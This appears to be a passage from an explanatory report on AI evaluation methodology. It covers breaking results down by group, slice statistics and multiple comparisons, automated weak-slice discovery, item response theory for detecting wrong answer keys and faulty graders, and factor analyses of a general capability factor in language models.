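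Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone to check whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose. The South African portraits had comparable resolution, and the members had a wide range of skin types. Face++ still misclassified 36.0% of the darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned people. The audit did not establish the cause. Darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the services' training data.

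*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that follow-up work found the audit had led the three companies to address the gaps. One later stopped developing face-analysis systems, and another said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

### Model cards and the choices behind a breakdown

Gebru also worked on model cards, one- or two-page documents that developers publish alongside a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) includes among its reasons for model cards that commercial face recognition had failed to detect Buolamwini's face. A card states the model's intended uses and test data, and gives results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups. It can also break results down by the equipment that captured the input or the conditions at the time.

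Mitchell and colleagues use a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why combinations of groups matter. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory jobs. The judges saw that it hired both women and Black people, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women.

Model cards became common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that having a card moderately increased a model's downloads. But a developer can publish a card without reporting any results by group. Barocas and colleagues observed in 2021 that outsiders had carried out most of the well-known breakdowns by group, perhaps because developers seldom disclosed their own.

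Barocas and colleagues set out the decisions behind an evaluation that breaks results down by group, including whether it is exploratory or confirmatory. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps, while a confirmatory one tests a hypothesis stated beforehand and has to account for everything else that could affect the result. They consider most of the well-known cases exploratory. Gender Shades is probably exploratory too, because although its portraits held pose and lighting fairly constant, the audit did not account for age, glasses, hairstyle or expression.

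An evaluator can deal with such additional factors in three ways, each with a drawback:

- Test on data that resemble real use. The gaps will then be those that users experience, but their cause may be something else. In a US government test of face recognition, systems failed more often to match two photos of the same person when that person was Asian, possibly because more time had passed between the photos.
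- Hold the factor constant. A test in good light, for example, would miss the fact that poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin.
- Vary the factor and report every combination. This gives the clearest answer but needs enough instances in each combination.

The choice of score also affects which gaps between groups are visible. If a face recognition system controls an office door, a false match lets a stranger in and a missed match locks an employee out, so a gap between groups in one error rate is little evidence of a gap in the other. A small absolute gap can also be a large relative one. If the missed-match rate is 1% for one group and 10% for another, the gap is only 9 percentage points, but people in the second group get locked out ten times as often.

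### How the mix of instances drives the average

As with easy and hard work, an average over any set of slices depends on their shares. If slice *g* has share *w*<sub>g</sub> of the instances and the system's accuracy on it is *a*<sub>g</sub>, the average is

$$\sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

Suppose a system gets 90% right on one slice and 60% on another. If the first slice makes up 80% of the benchmark and the second makes up the rest, the average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. If the slices were the same size, the average would be 75%.

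The same arithmetic shows that testing on the older face collections would have understated overall error. If Microsoft's classifier had kept its error rate in each of the four groups, its overall error on a collection with IJB-A's mix of groups would have been about 2.2%, compared with the 6.3% that Buolamwini and Gebru measured. IBM's would have been about 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

The mix can also decide which of two systems comes first, as it did for the invented systems A and B. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, give a real case from a benchmark that tests whether models follow formatting instructions. They sorted its questions by how well a set of language models had done on them:

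| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 80% | 45% |

Llama has the higher average if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral does if fewer are. On an even mix the two are almost level, at 62.0% and 62.5%. The benchmark has 494 questions in three equal classes (the third was too hard for either model), so each model's score on a class is based on about 165 questions. If we treat the models' scores as independent, Llama's 8-point lead on easy questions is about 2 standard errors and Mistral's 9-point lead on hard ones is about 1.7. The reversal is therefore less certain than it looks, though comparing the models question by question might settle it.

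Readers can reweight the slice scores to match their actual use, as in the example of the firm with mostly easy work, but the result is reliable only if the instances within each slice resemble their own. For example, Llama's 88% on easy formatting questions might not hold for easy questions about medical forms.

### Small slices and many comparisons

For a slice of *n* instances with accuracy *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors, or

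$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is 2.5 points for 1,000 instances, 5.5 points for 200 and 11 points for 50. Halving it takes four times as many instances. Comparisons between slices are even less certain because both scores vary. Two slices of 50 instances have to differ by about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The formula fails when a score is close to 0% or 100%. Gender Shades included only about 27 lighter-skinned women from South Africa's parliament. Face++ classified all of them correctly, so the formula gives a margin of zero. An exact binomial interval for the error rate runs from 0% to about 13%, which better reflects the uncertainty in such a small sample.

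Testing many slices also produces false alarms. Suppose a system is equally good at everything and an evaluator tests 40 slices at the 5% level. About two will look significantly different from the average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 87%. These chance differences can be large. With 50 instances in each slice and a true accuracy of 80% everywhere, the lowest of the 40 scores will typically be about 68%.

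The simplest remedy is to name a few slices before looking at the results, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. Evaluators who need to test all 40 can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.125% for each slice. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it widens the margin for a slice of 50 instances from 11 points to about 18, so the evaluator will miss many real weaknesses. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the slices it flags, which suits an exploratory search if evaluators will check the findings on new instances.

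Hierarchical models take another approach and pull each slice's score towards the overall mean, small slices more than large ones. In a simple version, the estimate for slice *g* is

$$\lambda\,\bar{s}_g+(1-\lambda)\,\bar{s},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_g}$$

Here *s̄*<sub>g</sub> is the slice's own score, *s̄* the overall mean, *n*<sub>g</sub> the number of instances in the slice and σ² the variance of a single score. The model estimates τ, the typical size of the true differences between slices, from the data. Suppose the overall mean is 80%, τ is 5 points and a slice scores 66%. With 50 instances, λ is about 0.44 and the estimate is about 74%, while with 1,000, λ is 0.94 and the estimate is about 67%.

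Barocas and colleagues recommend a relative of this method, mixed-effects regression, for combinations of groups and for data with several instances from one person. They warn that it often relies on strong assumptions about how the data vary. Estimates from these methods can also make a small group that the system serves badly look closer to average than it is. Evaluators should therefore print the raw score and the number of instances beside the estimates.

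### Finding weak slices automatically

People can't read through tens of thousands of instances to decide which features matter, so researchers have tried to automate the search. One such method, from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, builds a tree of skills in four stages:

1. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a short description of the skill it requires.
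2. A second model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the instances into between two and ten groups, then divides each group again, and continues down to single instances.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions below it.

The program then goes down the tree and tests whether the evaluated model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also weak. Without this rule, it might report "algebra" when the model has trouble only with abstract algebra. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

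Zeng and colleagues tested whether EvalTree could recover known weaknesses by generating results for an imaginary model with ten weak skills they had chosen. EvalTree mostly recovered these better than two earlier methods, which produce a flat list of weaknesses. Training a small Llama model on new problems aimed at its weak skills raised its MATH accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on general mathematics problems. But EvalTree tests many groups without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the user has to allow for this when setting the threshold.

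EvalTree groups questions by what they seem to require, which may not match where models fail. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses models' scores to choose the splits. A language model reads the questions and reference answers, but not the evaluated models' outputs, and proposes ten rules for dividing the questions, for example by answer format or number of reasoning steps. It then sorts the questions under each rule. To choose a rule, the program gives equal weight to how much the rule reduces the variance of scores within groups and how far it spreads different models' scores apart, and it penalises lopsided splits. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy, so a set with 75% accuracy has a variance of 0.1875. If a rule splits the set evenly into groups with 90% and 60% accuracy, the average variance falls to 0.165, a gain of 0.0225. A rule that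 gives two groups with 75% each gains nothing on this measure.

A rule chosen because it fits the scores may fit their noise, so the method needs to be tested on new instances. Chen and colleagues took 3,000 instances from each of four benchmarks, built the trees on half and tested five models' weak slices on the rest. They ranked the slices by severity in each half and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation was higher for TIDE than for EvalTree in 17 of the 19 cases where both methods gave a result. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it was 0.80 for TIDE and 0.21 for EvalTree. When the program picked rules at random, the correlation hardly changed, but the weak slices were only 1.5 points below the model's average, compared with 13.6 points for the full method.

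TIDE's weak slices on MMLU-Pro scored between 1.4 and 12.3 points below the model's average, so some were only slightly weak. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the drop was 20 to 33 points. But many of the BBH slices, such as closing brackets and sorting words alphabetically, are tasks that the benchmark's builders had already labelled, so an ordinary breakdown by task would have found them without any extra work.

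The comparisons between pairs of models need more caution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% and 86.2% on MMLU-Pro, but 61.9% and 81.0% on questions about anatomical structure. Those last two scores match 13 and 17 right answers out of 21. If the slice is that small, the 19-point gap comes from four questions and has a margin of error of about 27 points. TIDE's rules require at least 100 instances in a group when it builds the tree, and with that many, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the largest gap in the other comparison, a 41.2-point loss on large-number computation between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, also looks like a small fraction, 7/17. In both comparisons, Chen and colleagues picked the largest gap among many slices, and some large gap would appear even between two equally good models.

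When a benchmark has too few instances of some kind, evaluators can also write more. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new test cases, dividing a fixed budget between unexplored areas and those where the model has already failed, and then groups the failures into recurring patterns. This search is good at finding failures, but the failure rate on its test cases is a poor guide to how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

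### Who chooses the features, and what nobody recorded

Whoever built the benchmark or runs the test usually chooses the features. Developers know their system's parts and intended uses, while outsiders may notice groups that the developers overlooked. Neither can break results down by a feature that nobody recorded. Binette and Reiter mention research on "hidden stratification", in which a dataset contains important subgroups that its labels don't distinguish, so a system can fail on one of them unnoticed.

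Burnell and colleagues describe a vision system that seemed excellent at telling horses from ships but was relying on the background and on watermarks that named the source of the image. The system would still have looked excellent in a breakdown by animal or vehicle. A breakdown by watermark would have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to label the watermarks. Publishing the instances lets other people add such labels later.

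A missing label may be hard to supply when it describes a person. Asking people is the best way to learn their race or gender, but evaluators can't contact the people in most existing datasets. Guesses from photos can be wrong, and Barocas and colleagues question whether evaluators should impose such labels at all. Gender Shades, like the three services, used only the labels male and female, so it could not measure errors for people whom neither label fits. Some people may also object to any dataset that records their group, since others could misuse it.

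Automatic methods let a language model make part of the choice, but EvalTree and TIDE still work from the text of the question and its answer. If a benchmark contains only standard English, no way of dividing its instances will reveal that a model does worse for users who write in a particular dialect. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) therefore looks for both concepts that a benchmark fails to cover and concepts on which a model is weak.

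Even when the method finds a slice, the slice's name can mislead. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models, including Alpaca 13B, on a slice whose name began "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". The researchers read the instances and found many toxic requests. Voters had tended to prefer models that complied with these requests over models that refused, so GPT-4's low rank reflected voters' preferences rather than a lack of skill.

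## Using instance results to check the test itself

GPT-4 ranked below Alpaca 13B on one slice of Chatbot Arena because of how people had voted. Other surprising results come from a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a grader that rejects correct answers. The score matrix can help an evaluator find these faults, because a faulty instance often has a strange column of scores.

### Difficulty and discrimination

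Psychometricians check an instance with two statistics, difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of systems that answer the instance correctly, so, confusingly, a higher value means an easier instance. Discrimination is the correlation between success on the instance and the score on all the other instances. It is high when the systems that pass the instance also do well on the rest of the test.

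Suppose five systems score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the rest of a test, and consider two further instances:

| Score on the rest of the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| Instance Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.87 |

Write *x*<sub>j</sub> for system *j*'s result on the instance and *s*<sub>j</sub> for its score on the rest. Discrimination is then

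$$r=\frac{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})(s_j-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_j (s_j-\bar{s})^2}}$$

For X, the numerator is 3 and the two sums under the root are 1.2 and 10, which gives 3/√12, or 0.87. For Y, the numerator is −3. The two instances are equally difficult, but only the weaker systems and the middle one pass Y. This suggests that the answer key is wrong, or that the question has a second reading that stronger systems detect.

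The formula leaves the instance out of *s*<sub>j</sub> because otherwise the instance would be partly correlated with itself. Including it would change the two values to 0.92 and −0.72. The difference is negligible in a test with hundreds of instances.

Five systems are far too few in practice. If success on an instance had nothing to do with ability and three systems passed it, they would be the three weakest by chance one time in ten. Even with 66 systems, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.12 when the true correlation is zero. Low discrimination can have causes other than a wrong answer key. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts an instance as bad if it tests something outside the intended ability, such as coping with an odd format. Discrimination is undefined if every system passes an instance or every system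 fails it.

### Item response theory

Item response theory models the probability that a particular system answers a particular instance correctly. In its two-parameter logistic form, the probability that system *j* passes instance *i* is

$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

- θ<sub>j</sub> is the system's ability.
- *b*<sub>i</sub> is the instance's difficulty, defined as the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success. Here a higher value does mean a harder instance.
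- *a*<sub>i</sub> is the instance's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

A system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if *a* is 1 and 88% of the time if *a* is 2. A system one unit below the difficulty succeeds 27% and 12% of the time, respectively. Software estimates all the parameters together by searching for the values that make the observed score matrix most probable.

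The model puts systems and instances on the same scale, so its estimate of a system's ability accounts for which instances that system was given. This helps when the matrix is missing some results, provided that enough other systems have answered both hard and easy instances.

The model assumes that a single ability explains success on every instance, and that results are independent of one another once we know the abilities and the instance parameters. The second assumption is less likely to hold for language models, because many share training data and make the same mistakes. The formula also lets the chance of success fall to zero for weak systems, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing, and a four-parameter version adds a ceiling below 100%.

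The Rasch model is a simpler, one-parameter version in which every instance has the same discrimination. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a known theorem to connect this model to ordinary averages. If a system's average contains all the information that the test gives about the system's ability, the results must follow the Rasch model, and then no two instances can be negatively correlated. A clearly negative correlation therefore means that an instance is faulty or that the average leaves out some of that information, perhaps because the test measures several abilities.

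Batzner and colleagues fitted this one-parameter version to three datasets from Every Eval Ever. The word puzzles came out harder than the graduate-level science questions and varied more in difficulty. The team concludes that the science test may soon become too easy, while the puzzles will probably still include hard cases. But they fitted each dataset separately, with a different set of systems, so comparing difficulty across datasets assumes that the systems in each set were about equally able. Because the model treats every instance as equally discriminating, it also has no parameter that could single out one like Y.

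### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

The OpenEval team computed the two classical statistics for MMLU and for MMLU-Pro, whose builders added more wrong options, selected questions more carefully and had experts review them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives results for 66 models from before November 2023 on 567 MMLU instances, and for 72 models from after June 2024 on 1,000 MMLU-Pro instances:

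| Share of models that were right | MMLU instances | Mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro instances | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table omits 22 MMLU-Pro instances on which all the models scored the same. Over a third of MMLU-Pro was easy for the newer models, although its builders meant it to be harder than MMLU.

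MMLU-Pro also has a smaller proportion of poorly discriminating instances. Weighted by the number of instances, mean discrimination is 0.46 for MMLU-Pro and 0.23 for MMLU. Part of this gap is because very hard instances discriminate poorly in both benchmarks and MMLU has more of them. If MMLU-Pro had MMLU's mix of difficulties, its mean would be about 0.33, so a little under half of the gap would remain.

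The 144 hardest MMLU instances may be faulty. Models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and better models were no more likely to match the answer key. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, but so would questions with a tempting wrong option. Some MMLU-Pro instances also do a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones, despite that benchmark's expert review.

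The team sorted the 66 older models into six equal groups by their score on the rest of MMLU and plotted each group's success on three instances. On the instance with a discrimination of 0.84, success rose with overall score. On the other two, where discrimination was near zero or negative, some of the stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

The comparison between the benchmarks has a serious confound because the two groups of models differ in age and ability. MMLU-Pro's higher discrimination could come from better questions, a more varied group of models, or both. Running the same models on both benchmarks would separate these explanations.

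### Finding wrong keys and faulty graders

Truong and colleagues tested whether questions with suspicious statistics are actually flawed. For nine benchmarks, they computed each question's average correlation with all the others and gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each. The experts confirmed flaws in up to 42 of the 50 (84%), depending on the benchmark.

Some flaws would be hard to notice by reading the question. A Thai exam question asked how many nouns a passage contained. The right answer was seven, but text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, so the correct option was missing. In a test of harmful stereotypes, a slangy prompt asked for a character who was a scheming "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better than models that understood the slang.

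On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the main problem was the grader. For one question about a price, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Among the first 100 questions, the researchers found about 30 invalid ones, 28 of them because of grading faults. Someone with only the scores could have flagged these questions, but would have needed the models' replies to find the cause. Truong and colleagues report that revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

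Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked specifically for wrong keys, using 114 models and 20,986 instances. They fitted the four-parameter model to each instance twice. One fit assumed that a strong enough model would always match the key, and the other that it never would. If the second fit was better, they flagged the instance. They compared this with simpler ways of ranking instances by suspicion:

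| Ranking method | Wrong keys among the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the two fits | 95.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 91.5% |
| Low classical discrimination | 88.0% |
| Low *a* in the two-parameter model | 72.5% |

Classical discrimination did better here than the two-parameter model, so a more elaborate model is not always a better detector. These percentages exclude instances with no clear best answer. GPT-5.4 decided which answer keys were wrong after seeing the judgments of several strong models. This probably favours methods that look for disagreement among strong models, though removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking.

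None of these methods can prove that an answer key is wrong. If weak models guess and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong option, the scores look the same as they would if the key were wrong. Land and Bikel therefore treat their list as a queue for human review.

Wrong keys can also help detect contamination, because a model is unlikely to give a wrong answer that matches the key unless it has seen the key. On tests of preference, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, matched 78% of the suspect keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel say this is consistent with contamination, but that the model's developers may instead have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks.

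### How corrections change scores

The simplest way to measure the effect of faults in a test is to score the same model before and after they are fixed. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did this for a benchmark of office tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%, although the corrections affected only about 14% of the tasks.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks, reports a larger effect. For four of the benchmarks, physicists reviewed the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The other two had their own audits. Of 308 apparent errors across all six, the physicists attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. After corrections, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written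 questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory.

The first of these increases should be interpreted carefully because the scores before and after cover different questions. The team dropped 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. If it had also failed them all in the run that gave 47.3%, dropping them would have raised its score to about 82% without any change in its answers. The increase is therefore only as reliable as the physicists' judgments of those 86 questions. They did not review the questions that the model got right, some of which may also have faults.

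The CMT-Benchmark result is more convincing because the team kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them, and used the same grader before and after the repairs. The repairs may have made some questions easier by stating a missing assumption, but the team says it did not simplify the physics.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam instead of starting from one model's failures. They found 668 sound, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The smaller overall gain is a better guide to how much auditing a whole benchmark might change scores, though it covers different models and many subjects besides physics.

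Expert review before release doesn't prevent these problems. Three engineers had checked each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

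OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, some of the benchmark's tests were too lenient and passed incomplete solutions. An audit that looks only at failures would miss such tests, and correcting them would lower scores.

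### Dependence on the systems tested

The main limit of all these statistics is that they describe an instance relative to the systems that took the test, so they can change even when the question doesn't. Suppose three new systems, with scores of 6, 7 and 8 on the rest of the test, all pass instance X. Its difficulty changes from 0.6 to 0.75 and its discrimination falls from 0.87 to 0.76. If the evaluator then retires the two weakest systems, every remaining system passes X, so its difficulty is 1 and its discrimination is undefined.

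The OpenEval team checked how much this matters for MMLU-Pro by expanding its group to 122 models. It repeatedly drew random samples of 72 models and left out each developer's models in turn. The ranking of instances barely changed, with average correlations of at least 0.97 for both statistics. Values for individual instances were less certain, with a 90% interval for discrimination about 0.23 wide in the random samples. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that discrimination in one set of models predicted discrimination in another set drawn from the same population. Neither result guarantees that the values will hold for next year's models, which may be much stronger than any in the sample.

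Small groups of systems also make faults harder to find. When Land and Bikel used all 114 models, 98 of the 100 most suspicious instances had wrong answer keys. That number fell to 90 with 29 models and 71 with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and suggest updating the group every quarter. Few evaluators can afford to run that many models themselves, so most need shared archives of instance results.

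Item response theory does not remove the dependence. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies. Land and Bikel set the average ability of their 114 models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1, so an ability of 1 means one standard deviation above that average. If the analyst refits the scale with stronger models, the same system gets a lower number. Keeping the old instance parameters fixed avoids this, but the number still describes a system's standing among other systems. Ratings of what each instance demands would give the scale a meaning that does not depend on other systems.

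## How many dimensions the results contain

Item response theory usually gives each system a single ability. If that ability is enough to predict a system's results, a profile of several capabilities is hardly worth the extra work. Good evidence supports this objection, because AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. People's scores on different cognitive tests have an average correlation of only about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024).

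In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, explains why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Researchers now look for a similar general factor in AI models.

### Factor analysis with four tests

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. Suppose a large group of models takes four tests, with these invented correlations:

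| | Algebra | Geometry | Translation | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Translation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Summarising | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The simplest version of the calculation, called principal component analysis, has four steps:

1. Put every test on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4.
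2. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, where the squared weights add up to 1. Here each weight is ½, and the variance of the sum is a quarter of the total of all 16 numbers in the table, or 12/4 = 3. This first component explains 3/4, or 75%, of the variance.
3. Find the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are ½, ½, −½ and −½, so it contrasts mathematics with language. Its variance is 0.6, or 15% of the total. Two more components explain 5% each.
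4. Compute the loadings, which are the correlations between each test and each component. Every test has a loading of 0.87 on the first component. On the second, the mathematics tests have 0.39 and the language tests −0.39. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the component explains.

Principal component analysis divides up all the variance, including noise. Factor analysis in the strict sense sets aside the variance in each test that no other test shares. For the same table, an analyst could fit one general factor and a smaller factor for each pair of tests. The general factor would explain 60% of the variance and the smaller factors 20%, and the remaining 20% would be specific to single tests. A general factor's share therefore depends partly on the method, even when the correlations are the same.

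### One factor or three

Early studies of AI models disagreed about the number of factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it general achievement because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A 2023 study led by Burnell found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to tests that covered too narrow a range of abilities.

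The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because analysts can "rotate" a set of factors, replacing them with new combinations that explain the correlations equally well. In the four-test example, the first two components are a general component that explains 75% of the variance and a contrast that explains 15%. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a mathematics factor, with loadings of 0.89 on mathematics and 0.34 on language, and a language factor with those loadings reversed. Each explains 45% of the variance, and the correlations support both descriptions equally.

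Both studies came out before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Their findings may not apply to newer models.

### Evidence from newer models

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four of the benchmarks:

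| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% might mean that reasoning models are more specialised, but Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm it. Three components can reproduce any four models' scores exactly, whatever the tests measure. The last group also contains only strong models, which probably differed little on the older benchmarks, so noise would make up more of the remaining variance.

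Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is what remains after removing the general component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations become negative, with a mean of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If *K* tests have equal weight in the component, the remainders add up to zero for every model, and if they also have equal variances, their mean correlation has to be

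$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

For five tests this is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found, so the mean is not evidence of specialisation. More interestingly, MATH still correlated positively with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval, a coding test, at 0.53. This hints at two groups of skills, though 19 models is a small sample for that conclusion.

A wider set of tests gives a smaller general component. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models up to GPT-5, the first component explains about half the variance. The second component is only borderline larger than chance would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's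 Claude, hence "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using similar models, which could affect how large the first component looks.

The largest of the recent studies used individual answers. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed over 4,000 entries on six benchmarks from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and compared six possible structures. They chose a bifactor model, in which the chance of success on instance *i* of benchmark *k* depends on two abilities:

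$$P(x_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{i0}\theta_{j0}+a_{ik}\theta_{jk}-b_i)}}$$

Here θ<sub>j0</sub> is system *j*'s general ability and θ<sub>jk</sub> is an ability specific to the benchmark. The two *a* values measure how strongly the instance depends on each ability, and *b*<sub>i</sub> reflects the instance's difficulty.

Hardy and colleagues tested how well each structure predicted answers left out of the fit. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, a single-factor model rated the right one as more likely to be right about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the bifactor model. One number per system therefore predicts results on single instances quite well, though some of that 90% probably comes from differences in how easy the instances are. The bifactor model's benchmark-specific abilities remove about half of the remaining mistakes.

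Their general factor also rises steadily with model size, by about 1.05 units for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Size has almost no further effect on the factors specific to GPQA and BBH, two benchmarks of difficult reasoning, but it does affect the factor specific to MMLU-Pro.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that if size predicts every score so strongly, a general factor may mostly measure size indirectly. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size helps predict several capabilities, and those capabilities predict scores, with an allowance for measurement error. This removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an existing method that extracts capabilities with principal components. Kearns and Hardy's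 team both used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so their agreement about size is not independent confirmation.

A general factor that correlates with model size can still be useful, since larger models are better at most things. But it may not help a buyer choose between two large models from the same year.

A large first factor still appears in results from models released up to 2025, but there is little evidence on the newest models. This factor accounts for about half to 90% of the variance in scores, depending mainly on which tests and models the researchers included. The evidence for any particular additional factor is weaker.

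### Epoch AI's single scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the general factor to compare models that have not taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, models the average score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and α<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the two-parameter formula of item response theory, applied to a whole benchmark instead of one instance.

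The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. The method can connect two benchmarks despite these gaps if enough models have taken both, or if a chain of other benchmarks links them.

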